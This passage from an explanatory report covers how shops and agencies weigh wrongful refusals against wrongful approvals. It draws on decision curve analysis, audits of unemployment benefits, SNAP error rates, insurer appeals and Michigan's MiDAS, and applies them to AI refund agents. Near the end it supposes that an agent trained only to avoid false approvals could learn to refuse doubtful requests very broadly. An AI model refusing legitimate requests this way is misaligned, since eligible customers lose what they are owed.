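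Another approach is to ask the operator at what probability they would be indifferent between approving and denying. Doctors do this in *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor deciding when to take a biopsy for prostate cancer. She wouldn't take one at a 1% risk of cancer and would at 99%, so the questioner narrows the range from both ends until she is unsure. If she would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, her threshold is 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so she treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

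A shop manager could answer the same kind of question about customers: "If 100 people came in with this story, how many would have to qualify before you refunded them all?" An answer of 25 implies that the manager considers a false denial three times as bad as a false approval.

The operator doesn't always have to settle on one figure. Decision curve analysis compares policies over a range of thresholds, using a score called *net benefit*. For refunds, leaving out the division by the number of requests, it is

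net benefit = correct approvals − false approvals × t/(1 − t)

Suppose the manager can only say that her threshold, t, is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.33. In the 1,000-request example, the original agent made 855 correct approvals and 20 false ones, while approving everybody would give 900 and 100. At a threshold of 0.25, the agent scores 848 and approving everybody scores 867. At 0.33, the agent scores 845 and approving everybody scores 850. Approving everybody scores higher at every threshold up to 0.36, so the manager can already tell that the agent is too strict. Lowering the agent's threshold would do better than approving everybody. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, similarly reports results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9.

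This method's weakness is that people may not think in probabilities. A manager who hears "How sure must you be?" may take it as a test of her diligence and give a higher figure than she would defend. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* avoids this problem by having doctors rate their regret over each error from 0 to 100. If the manager rated a wrong refusal 60 and a wrong refund 20, her threshold would be 20/(20 + 60) = 0.25. But she may not mean that a wrong refusal is exactly three times as bad as a wrong refund.

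### Choosing between error tables

*Metric elicitation* replaces the number with a series of choices. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, show a person two tables of errors and ask which she prefers. For example, the manager might compare these results for 1,000 refund requests:

- 18 false denials and 33 false approvals
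- 5 false denials and 53 false approvals

If she prefers 5 false denials and 53 false approvals to 18 and 33, avoiding 13 false denials is worth 20 extra false approvals to her, so her cost ratio is below 13/20, or 0.65. If she prefers the second pair, it is above 0.65. Each answer rules out part of the range, and a computer picks the next pair from the remaining range. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so doubling the precision takes only a few more questions. The method also tolerates some inconsistent answers.

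Published medical results sometimes allow the same comparison. In *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 20% threshold avoided 31 prostate biopsies compared with an existing rule and missed no additional significant cancers. A 30% threshold avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more significant cancers. A doctor who prefers 30% to 20% accepts six more missed cancers to avoid 34 more biopsies, 28 of them unnecessary, so she treats a missed cancer as less than five times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

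Ali and colleagues first tested the method with real people using breast cancer data, asking each of ten participants to make up to about 20 comparisons. It estimated that six of them considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm, and estimates for the whole group ranged from 1.8 to 31 times. The researchers then asked each person 15 more questions. The estimated ratios predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine participants and 73% for the other. This accuracy is hard to interpret because the study didn't compare the method with a simpler one, and a fairly inaccurate ratio can still predict an easy choice.

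The participants found comparing tables easier than naming a ratio. They also wanted to know how each error would affect a patient financially and emotionally. A shop should therefore explain that "18 false denials" means 18 customers who each lose $80 and may not come back. The harder problem is that the shop can't fill in the tables when the clause is unclear, because it doesn't know which past decisions were wrong.

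### Asking for rulings on cases

A manager who struggles with ratios may find it easy to decide a specific case. The agent could describe a kettle that a customer boiled once, dried and repacked, and ask whether to refund it. It could then ask about an identical kettle with a faint water mark. If the manager refunds the clean kettle but not the marked one, the agent has learned that the mark matters to the manager.

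When the facts of a case are certain, the manager's ruling shows how she reads the clause but not how she weighs the two errors. To learn how she weighs them, the agent has to ask about a case where the policy's meaning is settled but the facts are uncertain: "Suppose the policy allows one test. Of ten customers with this story, six boiled the kettle once and four used it for weeks, but you can't tell which. Would you refund them all?" If she says yes, her threshold for approval is at most 0.6, which means she considers a false approval at most 1.5 times as bad as a false denial.

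A ruling can also reflect goodwill rather than the policy. The manager might refund the marked kettle because she thinks the clause allows it, or because the customer has shopped there for years. The agent should ask her separately whether the policy allows the refund and whether she would give it even if it didn't. Otherwise the agent may treat one favour as a rule for every customer.

### Working backwards from past decisions

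The shop may already have thousands of decisions on file. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how to infer from such records how a person weighs false approvals against false denials. If an analyst knows how likely each past request was to qualify, the threshold is the probability at which the decisions switch from refusal to approval.

Only decisions in doubtful cases reveal how an operator weighs false approvals against false denials. Whether an official quarantines a traveller with symptoms and no test reveals something about how the official weighs freedom against public health, whereas anyone would release a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative. Likewise, refunds on kettles in sealed boxes don't reveal a shop's threshold for approving refunds. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed to learn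 the threshold is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the permitted error in the threshold and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving either p or ε doubles the number of decisions needed.

This method takes none of the manager's time and uses decisions that had real consequences. But the agent can confuse what staff valued with what they believed, because different combinations of the two can produce the same records. Suppose a clerk refused every request involving a test-boiled kettle, and the agent gives each request a 60% chance of qualifying. If the clerk also thought 60%, his threshold was above 0.6 and his cost ratio above 1.5:1. If he thought the clause almost certainly ruled out tests, and put the chance at 10%, his refusals are consistent with a ratio of 1:3.

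Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that the analyst and the decision-maker work from the same probabilities, but an unclear clause makes this doubtful. They prove that an analyst can still work out how the two errors are weighed by some imperfect decision-makers, such as those who ignore part of the evidence, but only with further assumptions about how those decision-makers go wrong.

A shop can reduce the problem by using only cases where the clause was clear and the facts were in doubt. It could also ask clerks to write down a probability with each decision for a few weeks. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) infers cost ratios from AI models' decisions about emergency patients, and measures how often a model's decisions match what its stated probabilities and the inferred threshold imply. The shop could run the same check on its clerks. If a clerk's decisions often fail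 it, no single ratio describes them.

Even a consistent ratio between the two errors may not be the one the shop wants. A clerk whose manager complains about undeserved refunds but never hears about wrong refusals has good reason to refuse too often.

### Three answers that disagree

Suppose the kettle manager answers three questions. The last two columns give the expected errors in the 1,000-request example if the agent followed each answer.

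| Question | Answer | Cost ratio | Threshold | False denials | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many wrong refunds are as bad as one wrong refusal? | Three | 1:3 | 0.25 | 5 | 53 |
| How many in 100 must qualify before you would refund them all? | About 33 | 1:2 | 0.33 | 7 | 47 |
| How many wrong refusals would you accept for each wrong refund? | Two | 2:1 | 0.67 | 29 | 26 |

The conflict between the answers becomes obvious only when the agent converts them to thresholds. Ratios of 1:3 and 1:2 both mean that a wrong refusal is the worse error, while 2:1 means that a wrong approval is.

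Averaging the answers would be a mistake. The average of the three ratios gives a threshold of 0.49, while the average of the three thresholds is 0.42, so the decision on a request with a 45% chance would depend on which average the agent used. The manager may well have misunderstood one question, too, in which case her answer to it shouldn't count.

The agent should instead ask about a case where the conflicting answers lead to different decisions. The widest gap is between 0.33 and 0.67, so a case with a 50% chance of qualifying works well: "A hundred customers return kettles. Fifty qualify for a refund, but you can't tell which. Would you refund all of them or none?"

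Suppose she says she would refund them all. Her cost ratio must then be below 1, which rules out 2:1. When the agent asks what she meant by "two", she explains that last month's report showed 45 wrong refusals and 20 wrong refunds, which seemed normal to her. She was describing how often each error happens, not how bad it is. If she had chosen to refuse them all, the agent would have needed to revisit her other two answers, and perhaps ask whether she was thinking of different customers, such as people who buy a kettle for a party.

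The agent doesn't need to ask her to choose between 1:3 and 1:2, because the more precise answer would gain the shop very little. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.33 adds two wrong refusals and prevents six wrong refunds. A wrong refusal costs $240 and a wrong refund costs $80, so the shop loses about $480 and saves about the same. Raising the threshold to 0.67 would add 24 wrong refusals and prevent only 27 wrong refunds, for a net loss of about $3,600, so it was worth her time to rule out 2:1.

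### Costs and counts

The manager's confusion is common because people express both costs and counts as ratios. A cost ratio describes a trade at the threshold. If four requests each have a 25% chance of qualifying, refusing them all prevents three false approvals and causes one false denial, on average. Somebody with a cost ratio of 1:3 considers one false denial as bad as three false approvals, so 25% is their threshold.

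The number of each type of error also depends on how many requests qualify and how well the agent can tell which ones do. With a cost ratio of 2:1, the agent in the table makes 29 false denials and 26 false approvals when 900 of the 1,000 requests qualify. If only 500 qualify and the agent adjusts its probabilities, it makes about 84 false denials and 32 false approvals at the same cost ratio.

The best-known ratio of this kind comes from William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many lawyers have concluded from this that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) points out that this threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.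 It could produce any ratio, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, depending on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) instead treats Blackstone's ten as an estimate of how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, in which case the threshold formula gives 91%.

Since 2009, Philadelphia's probation department has used a statistical model to predict which people on probation will commit a serious crime within two years, so that officers can supervise them more closely. Barnes and Hyatt, who built the model, report a "cost ratio" of about 2.6 in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (2012), meaning that missing a serious offender is 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling somebody high-risk. But they get this figure by dividing 11,700 wrong high-risk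 labels by 4,468 missed offenders, which measures how often each error happened, not how bad it was. If the bell-curve model from the refund example roughly fits these data, the department labelled people high-risk when their chance of committing a serious crime was above about 18%, which implies that it treated a missed offender as about 4.5 times as bad as a wrong label.

### How stable the answers are

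When Barnes and Hyatt asked Philadelphia's officials for an error ratio, the officials first said ten. The department could handle about 15% of its cases as high-risk, but a model built on that ratio labelled far more people that way. After a few more attempts, the officials settled on a model with a ratio of 2.6.

It makes sense to reconsider a number after seeing its effects, so an agent should show the manager the expected errors before it adopts her ratio. But the final Philadelphia figure reflects the number of probation officers as well as the harm of each error. If the department hired more officers, it might want a different figure even if the harms stayed the same. Barnes told the National Institute of Justice that balancing the errors "is not the job of the team's statisticians", because the agency's leaders have to live with the consequences.

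The eight studies of Blackstone's ratio that Uhl reviews suggest that people's answers also depend on the question. American and Estonian students would free fewer guilty people to save an innocent one in murder cases than in embezzlement or traffic cases, and a national sample in the Netherlands also gave lower ratios for more serious crimes. In another study, 26% of participants changed their preference when asked which error they would rather suffer themselves. The share of people who think it worse to convict the innocent fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the surveyed countries between 1985 and 2006.

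The answers a survey offers probably matter too. In a 2016 Cato Institute survey that Uhl describes, 40% of Americans said they would rather have 20,000 innocent people in prison than 20,000 guilty people free. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, which draws on surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, found that 63% of people called the two errors equally bad when they had that option. These attitudes are meaningful, because mock jurors who thought the errors equally bad, or wrongful acquittals worse, were more likely to convict. So far, reminding jurors of Blackstone's principle hasn't changed that.

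Most of these results compare different groups, crimes or years. Only the 26% figure shows the same people changing their minds, so the surveys are weak evidence about how consistent one manager's answers would be. But they give an operator good reason to ask in more than one way and to specify the type of request. The operator should ask again if prices or fraud change.

### Recording the answer

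Once the manager has answered, the shop needs to write down her answer in a form that the agent can use.

| Form | What the shop might write | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten clause | "You may boil a kettle once to test it. We will refund it if it is clean and complete." | Settles many cases at once, and customers can read it | Leaves doubt about the facts, and "clean" is still vague |
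| Worked cases | "Faint water mark: refund. Limescale: refuse, because we can't resell the kettle." | Shows distinctions that are hard to define | The agent may copy the wrong detail, especially if no reason is given |
| Stated ratio | "Wrongly refusing a kettle refund is three times as bad as wrongly paying one." | Covers cases that nobody foresaw | Needs reliable probabilities and an agent that follows the ratio |
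| Spending limits | "Refund up to $100 per customer and $5,000 a month without asking." | Easy to check, and limits the damage if the agent misreads a clause | Does nothing to limit false denials |
| Questions to escalate | "Ask before refusing anyone because a clause is unclear." | Works before the shop has made up its mind | Takes up staff time and causes delays |

Most shops will need more than one of these. If the operator rewrites the clause to make clear that one test is allowed, the agent still won't know how sure it must be that the customer boiled the kettle only once. A stated ratio sets that required probability but doesn't explain what the clause means.

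The shop should write the ratio in words, because an agent could read "1:3" the wrong way round or treat it as a target for the number of errors. It should also record the dollar amounts, because the ratio can change with the price of the item. Suppose wrongly refusing a refund loses the shop $160 in trade, whether the item is a kettle or a $900 coffee machine. For the coffee machine, the wrong refusal costs $1,060 in all, and the threshold is 900 / (900 + 1,060) = 0.46. An agent that applied the kettle ratio to coffee machines would be far too lenient.

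A spending limit should come with instructions for what the agent does when it reaches the limit. If the agent reaches a $5,000 monthly limit on the 20th, it shouldn't deny a kettle refund that it would have approved on the 19th. It should pass the request to the manager, who can raise the limit.

When she answers an escalated question, the shop should add her ruling to the clause or the worked cases, with the date and her reason, so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

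## Evidence from benefit claims, insurance and fraud detection

Governments, insurers and banks decided doubtful claims long before AI agents did. Some of them have counted their mistakes, but most count only false approvals or only false denials. US unemployment insurance is an exception, because officials regularly re-examine random samples of both paid and refused claims.

### Auditing payments and denials

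State agencies run unemployment insurance in the US, and the federal Department of Labor oversees them. Under a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, each state draws a random sample of its decisions every week, and independent investigators check them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the yearly minimum at 480 paid claims (360 in the ten smallest states) and 150 denials in each of three categories:

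- *Monetary* denials, where the agency finds that the worker earned too little before losing the job.
- *Separation* denials, which depend on why the job ended. The worker may have quit without good cause, or the employer may have fired her for misconduct.
- *Nonseparation* denials, which depend on what happens while she is claiming. She may not have looked for work, for example, or may have failed to report income.

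The investigators start from the original file but also interview people again and collect new evidence, as O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project. The new evidence can reveal wrong denials that the file appears to support. For example, if an employer under-reported a worker's wages, a second official who read only the file would also deny her claim.

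In the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65% of unemployment benefits and underpaid 0.50%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. O'Rourke reports that 11.26% of monetary denials, 11.05% of separation denials and 12.94% of nonseparation denials were improper in 2023. Over ten years, the share of all denials that were improper ranged from 9% to 19%.

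The overpayment and denial rates can't be compared directly because the first is a share of dollars and the second is a share of decisions. Woodbury and Vroman (2001), in *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, converted denials into dollars using a five-state pilot of the audit from 1997–98. They estimated that workers nationwide wrongly lost between $565 million and $625 million in fiscal 1998, or just over 3% of regular benefits. The regular audit doesn't estimate this loss. If the share was still 3% in the year to June 2025, workers lost about $1.1 billion, compared with overpayments of about $4.6 billion. Wrongful denials would then do more total harm if withholding a dollar from an eligible worker is more than about four times as bad as overpaying one.

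An "improper denial" is also slightly broader than a false denial, because investigators check only the agency's reason for refusing the claim. A worker may have had good cause to quit but still not qualify for another reason. In Massachusetts, this was true of about a quarter of the errors in separation denials.

Figures for individual states are rough. If 12% of a sample of 150 denials are improper, the margin of error is about five percentage points. That is precise enough to show that Georgia, where 35% of monetary denials were improper, has a problem, but not to rank most states.

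### An eligible worker's chance of refusal

The share of denials that are wrong doesn't show how often eligible workers are refused. The pilot gives enough information to estimate both rates for the same five states.

| Decision | Number decided | Share denied | Share of denials that were wrong | Share of eligible claims denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 941,000 | 10.6% | 16% | 2% |
| Separation | 295,000 | 60.8% | 8.7% | 12% |
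| Nonseparation | 265,000 | 60.6% | 15% | 19% |

The last column is calculated from Woodbury and Vroman's figures. It divides wrong denials by the sum of approvals and wrong denials, which assumes that every approval was right. Some were surely wrong, so the true percentages are probably a little higher.

Separation denials were the least likely to be wrong, but an eligible worker was about six times as likely to be wrongly denied in a separation decision as in a monetary one. This is because agencies denied 61% of the claims they examined for separation problems and only 11% of those they examined for earnings. Agencies check everyone's earnings but make a separation decision only when something about the end of the job looks doubtful, so the 12% applies only to workers whose claims were already in doubt.

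Appeals and the agencies' own corrections fixed only a minority of the errors. They reduced the share of monetary denials that were wrong from 16% to 11%, of separation denials from 8.7% to just over 6%, and of nonseparation denials from 15% to 13%. If an operator relies on appeals to correct an agent's false denials, most of those denials will probably stand unless its applicants are much more persistent than these workers.

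A correction can also come too late. Workers who appeal a denial usually have to keep filing weekly claims to be paid for those weeks, and O'Rourke notes that some don't realise this. Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the workers whose denials auditors found improper, probably because of its rules on when a decision becomes final.

### Records and judgement

Monetary and separation denials had almost the same error rate in 2023, and in the pilot the monetary denials were wrong nearly twice as often, even though separation decisions require more judgement. A monetary decision compares recorded wages with a fixed minimum. A separation decision can depend on whether a worker had "good cause" to quit, which is vague and varies by state. At the time of the pilot, New Jersey accepted only reasons connected with the job, while Nebraska also accepted good personal reasons.

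A clear rule gives the wrong answer when it is applied to wrong facts. If an employer treats an employee as an independent contractor, her wages never reach the state's records and she seems to have earned nothing. According to O'Rourke, normal procedures could not have detected 45% of the improper monetary denials (those based on earnings) in 2023, compared with 21% of the improper separation denials (those based on why the worker left the job). In half of the improper separation denials, the agency had spotted the issue but took the wrong action.

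Agencies also skip steps. In most states, a worker who fails the usual earnings test can still qualify on more recent wages, but only 39% of the workers denied on earnings in those states received a decision on this second test. When agencies recalculated a worker's eligibility using the same period, 56% of the denials were improper.

The nonseparation denials provide some evidence that denials requiring more judgement are more often wrong. Denials for late or missing reports were improper 9% of the time, denials for not looking for work 16%, and a mixed group that includes denials for refusing "suitable work" 22%. But the mixed group also covers immigration status and seasonal jobs, so the vagueness of "suitable work" may not explain the group's high rate.

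The audit probably also misses some errors of interpretation. Its investigators work for the state, so if an agency has always read "good cause" too narrowly, they may do the same and mark its refusals as correct. Re-interviewing the worker would show why she quit, but not whether the agency interprets the law correctly. The similar error rates are therefore weak evidence that agencies interpret vague terms as well as they apply earnings tests.

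Better information could reduce both kinds of error. Raderman and McCabe (*Separation anxiety*, 2025) point out that agencies often can't verify eligibility before they have to pay. They recommend that the US copy Canada and require employers to issue a certificate explaining why each job ended, which would help agencies tell eligible workers from ineligible ones. But a certificate can't settle what counts as good cause, and an employer may not describe a disputed dismissal fairly.

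### Do agencies reduce the error that gets them into trouble?

The U.S. Department of Labor measures both improper payments and improper denials of unemployment benefits, but its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 14-26* (2026) sets a limit only on improper payments. A state must write a corrective action plan if its improper payments reach 10%. The closest requirement for denials is that 75% of sampled separation and nonseparation decisions pass a quality review. The letter's top priority is to prevent fraud and recover improper payments, and states that keep performing badly can lose administrative funding.

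States must meet a target of making 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, so an agency can't avoid overpayments by investigating every claim for months. But it can meet this target and still deny too many people, because the target covers only claims that it pays.

There is little sign that improper payments have fallen or that wrongful denials have risen. If agencies simply reduced the error that gets them into trouble, improper payments should have fallen, and wrongful denials might have risen. U.S. Department of Labor figures show improper payments above 10% in 19 of the 22 fiscal years from 2004 to 2025. The latest rate is 13.14%, and the goal for 2026 is 9.9%. The North Carolina State Auditor found that the state's rate averaged 22%, more than twice the federal limit. The national rate for each type of improper denial has mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011.

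Officials have also accepted high rates of improper payment when the alternative seemed worse. A federal web page on the Employment & Training Administration, which oversees unemployment insurance, describes an 18.92% rate of improper and unknown payments as "tolerable" because reducing it further would disproportionately increase another risk. That judgement implies a relative weighting of the two risks, but nobody can check it without knowing the weights.

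The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, offers a better test because the penalties are much larger. Its *payment error rate* adds overpayments and underpayments. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, the rate leaves out benefits that a state wrongly denies altogether. Suppose a household should receive $180 a month. If the state pays only $100, it records an $80 error, but if it wrongly refuses the whole claim, it records no payment error.

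A separate measure, the *case and procedural error rate*, covers denied, suspended and terminated benefits. It was 38.34% in fiscal 2025, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026). USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) explains that since fiscal 2012 the rate has also covered late decisions and faulty notices, so a correct refusal with an unclear letter can count as an error. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 38% of the households should have received benefits. Oklahoma's rate fell from 68% to 18% between two successive winters. Such a sudden drop probably owes more to better letters or procedures than to better judgement about who qualifies.

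Only the payment error rate in SNAP carries financial penalties, according to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. A wrongful denial does not add to what a state owes. The penalties will grow from October 2027, when states with payment error rates above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of their residents' benefits, Grocery Dive reports. For a state that issues $1 billion a year, exceeding 6% would cost at least $50 million.

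The case and procedural rate, which is unpenalised, has so far improved faster than the payment error rate. The payment error rate fell from 10.93% in fiscal 2024 (USDA, 2025) to 10.62% in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026), while the case and procedural rate fell from 43.81% to 38.34%. The case and procedural rate kept falling in the next five months, to 36.37% from 40.82% a year earlier, and improved in 39 of the 53 states and territories.

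These figures barely test the new penalties. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out in its *Special Statement* (2026) that the law creating the penalties passed near the end of fiscal 2025, so that year's results mostly reflect earlier practice. Changes in Arizona and Georgia are worrying, though. FRAC (2026) reports that Arizona lost half of its SNAP caseload between January 2025 and February 2026, and that Georgia's fell by more than half a million people. FRAC blames the focus on payment errors. The case and procedural error rate also rose, from 35% to 42% in Arizona and from 77% to 83% in Georgia. But the same law expanded SNAP's work requirements, so part of the fall in caseloads may reflect stricter rules, correctly applied. Neither error rate covers people who gave up before applying.

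South Dakota and Idaho had the lowest payment error rates in fiscal 2025, at 2.47% and 3.85%, according to News From The States, and also the two lowest case and procedural error rates. This suggests that good administration can reduce both errors at once, though two small states don't prove a general rule. The evidence does show that a state can look accurate on the measure that carries financial penalties while nobody knows how many eligible households it refuses. It doesn't show that agencies reliably reduce whichever error they are penalised for.

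### What appeals can and can't reveal

Private health insurers publish much less about their denials than unemployment agencies do. The most striking figures come from Medicare Advantage, private plans that Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans often require approval before treatment, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). The denial rate was 6.4% in 2023, Open Minds' *Medicare Advantage Plans Denied 4.1 Million Prior Authorization Requests In 2024* reports. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won 80.7% of those appeals.

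The 80.7% success rate applies only to the 11.5% of denials that were appealed. Successful appeals therefore make up 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose two insurers each deny 100 requests, 20 of them wrongly. At the first, ten patients appeal and eight of them qualify, so the insurer reverses 80% of the appealed denials. At the second, appealing is easier, so 40 patients appeal and 16 of them qualify, for a rate of 40%. The lower rate makes the second insurer look more accurate, but both made the same number of wrong denials, and the second corrected twice as many.

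Appealed denials can be unrepresentative of denials as a whole. Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than average, but some patients with strong cases are too ill or too tired to appeal. A random sample of all denials avoids this problem. Federal inspectors reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that share had also applied in 2024, only about 4% of the unappealed denials would have been wrong, compared with 81% of the appealed ones. This comparison is rough because the inspectors and the appeal reviewers may have used different standards.

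An insurer may reverse a denial even if the first reviewer reasoned well. If the doctor won the appeal by attaching a missing scan, the insurer could prevent the next false denial by asking for the scan rather than lowering its approval threshold. An insurer might also give in because fighting the appeal costs more than paying for the treatment.

Appeals are even less informative in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. Insurers there denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. These claims are mostly for payment after treatment, so the lower reversal rate doesn't show that marketplace plans are fairer than Medicare Advantage plans. Patients can ask an outside reviewer to decide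 if the insurer upholds a denial, but KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* counts only 5,881 such appeals, or 4% of upheld denials.

Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* reports reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid managed care and 43% for marketplace plans. New disclosure rules are less useful than they could be because insurers have to disclose only percentages, not the number of requests. Earlier data showed that Medicare Advantage plans that required approval more often denied a smaller share of requests, but a plan with a lower denial rate can still deny more requests in total. For example, a plan that reviews 1,000 requests and denies 5% would refuse 50, while a plan of the same size that reviews 300 and denies 10% would refuse 30.

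### When fraud is rare

Fraud detection has a different problem. Even a very good detector will mostly flag honest people if nearly everybody is honest.

Suppose a bank processes a million card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 95% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. Its d′, a measure of how well a system tells cases apart, is about 4.0, far higher than the returns agent's 2.49.

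| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 flags, 9,990 are false, or 91%. The detector flags only a small share of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. If fraud made up 10% of payments, only 9% of the same detector's flags would be false. For half of its flags to be correct at the original fraud rate, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest payments.

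The bank may still be right to act on fraud flags when a high share of them are false. With the costs in Elkan's card example, it should refuse a payment that is 91% likely to be honest if the amount is above about $240, and let smaller ones through. Texting the customer would be better still, since it costs a few cents and a quick reply could confirm whether the payment is honest.

The same flag can't justify a harsher response, such as an accusation of fraud. Suppose missing a fraud costs $2,000 and wrongly accusing an honest person does $10,000 of harm. An accusation is then justified only if the chance of fraud is at least 83%, but for the average flag in the table it is only 9%. A system that treats a flag as proof of fraud will therefore do great damage even if its detector is excellent.

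### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a flawed computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud, and in many cases let it decide without human review. MiDAS looked for mismatches between what workers and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income.

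The system then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. A missing reply is very weak evidence if innocent people never saw the questions. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could seize wages and tax refunds.

When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, it reversed 93% of them. It also reversed 44% of the findings in a group of cases where staff had played some part. Cases were included whether or not the person had appealed, so the figures avoid the main weakness of the Medicare Advantage data. But they measure only false accusations, because a review of people accused of fraud can't show how many frauds MiDAS missed.

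The drop from 93% to 44% suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But an error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The staff worked with the same mismatched records as the computer, and a person who checks its conclusions against those records may easily repeat its mistakes. The unemployment audit's investigators, by contrast, would have interviewed the worker and her employer.

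MiDAS also shows why one faulty rule does more damage than one careless official. An official who misunderstands how to spread quarterly earnings wrongs only the people on her caseload, whereas MiDAS applied the faulty method across the whole state for nearly two years.

### Honest payments that banks decline

A bank soon hears about most of the fraud it lets through, because cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. It hears much less about the honest payments it declines. The customer may use another card or give up, and no later evidence shows whether the declined payment was honest. The kettle shop is in the opposite position, since it hears from customers it wrongly refuses but not from those it wrongly refunds.

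The bank can therefore draw wrong conclusions from its records. Suppose it declines every payment from a certain country because of three early frauds. It won't see how many of the later payments were legitimate, and a model trained only on approved payments will have no recent examples from that country to correct the rule. The bank could find out by contacting the customers or by letting a small random share of these payments through.

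Reliable public figures on wrongly declined card payments are hard to find. Official card statistics generally count successful fraud, and most of the widely quoted estimates of wrong declines come from companies that sell fraud detection, which benefit from high estimates. Some estimates rely on shoppers' memories, and a shopper may not know whether the bank suspected fraud or the card had expired. Others count the full value of each declined purchase as lost, even if the customer then paid with another card. There seems to be no public audit of declined payments comparable to the one for unemployment claims, so an exact national rate or dollar total deserves little trust.

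AI shopping assistants may make false declines even harder to notice. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that an assistant whose payment fails might switch to another shop or abandon the purchase, and the customer might never see the decline. The article gives no figures for how often this happens. If it became common, banks would stop receiving even the few complaints they get now.

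### What carries over to AI agents

The strongest lesson for an operator is that complaints, appeals and denial rates can't replace reviewing random samples of both approvals and denials. The review needs enough new evidence to catch errors in the case file. Both points apply whether a caseworker or a language model made the decision.

The error rates themselves don't carry over, because they reflect particular laws, employers' records and the mix of people who claimed.

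Evidence about penalties may not apply to AI agents either. A federal target affects decisions only through state budgets, managers and thousands of caseworkers, which may help explain why improper payments have stayed so high. A developer, however, can train an agent directly on a score. If that score counted only false approvals, the agent could learn to refuse doubtful requests far more thoroughly than any state agency has.

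An agent can apply a bad rule as widely as MiDAS did, but its mistakes should be easier to correct. Michigan's staff had to reopen old cases, but an agent that had recorded its reasons could redo the affected decisions within hours.

Past audits contain much more evidence about mistaken facts than about unclear policies. If an agent and its auditor both assume that a single test boil makes a kettle "used", the audit will find no error, however many customers the shop wrongly refuses. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide what "used" means before an audit can count those refusals correctly.

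## How language-model agents decide unclear cases

Researchers have tested language-model agents on return requests with no settled answer, on predictions they might get wrong, and on computer commands that a user may not have authorised. Most of the models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may well score differently. Few of the studies were designed to measure how a model weighs false approvals against false denials, but their results provide a good deal of evidence about it.

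### One return request, several outcomes

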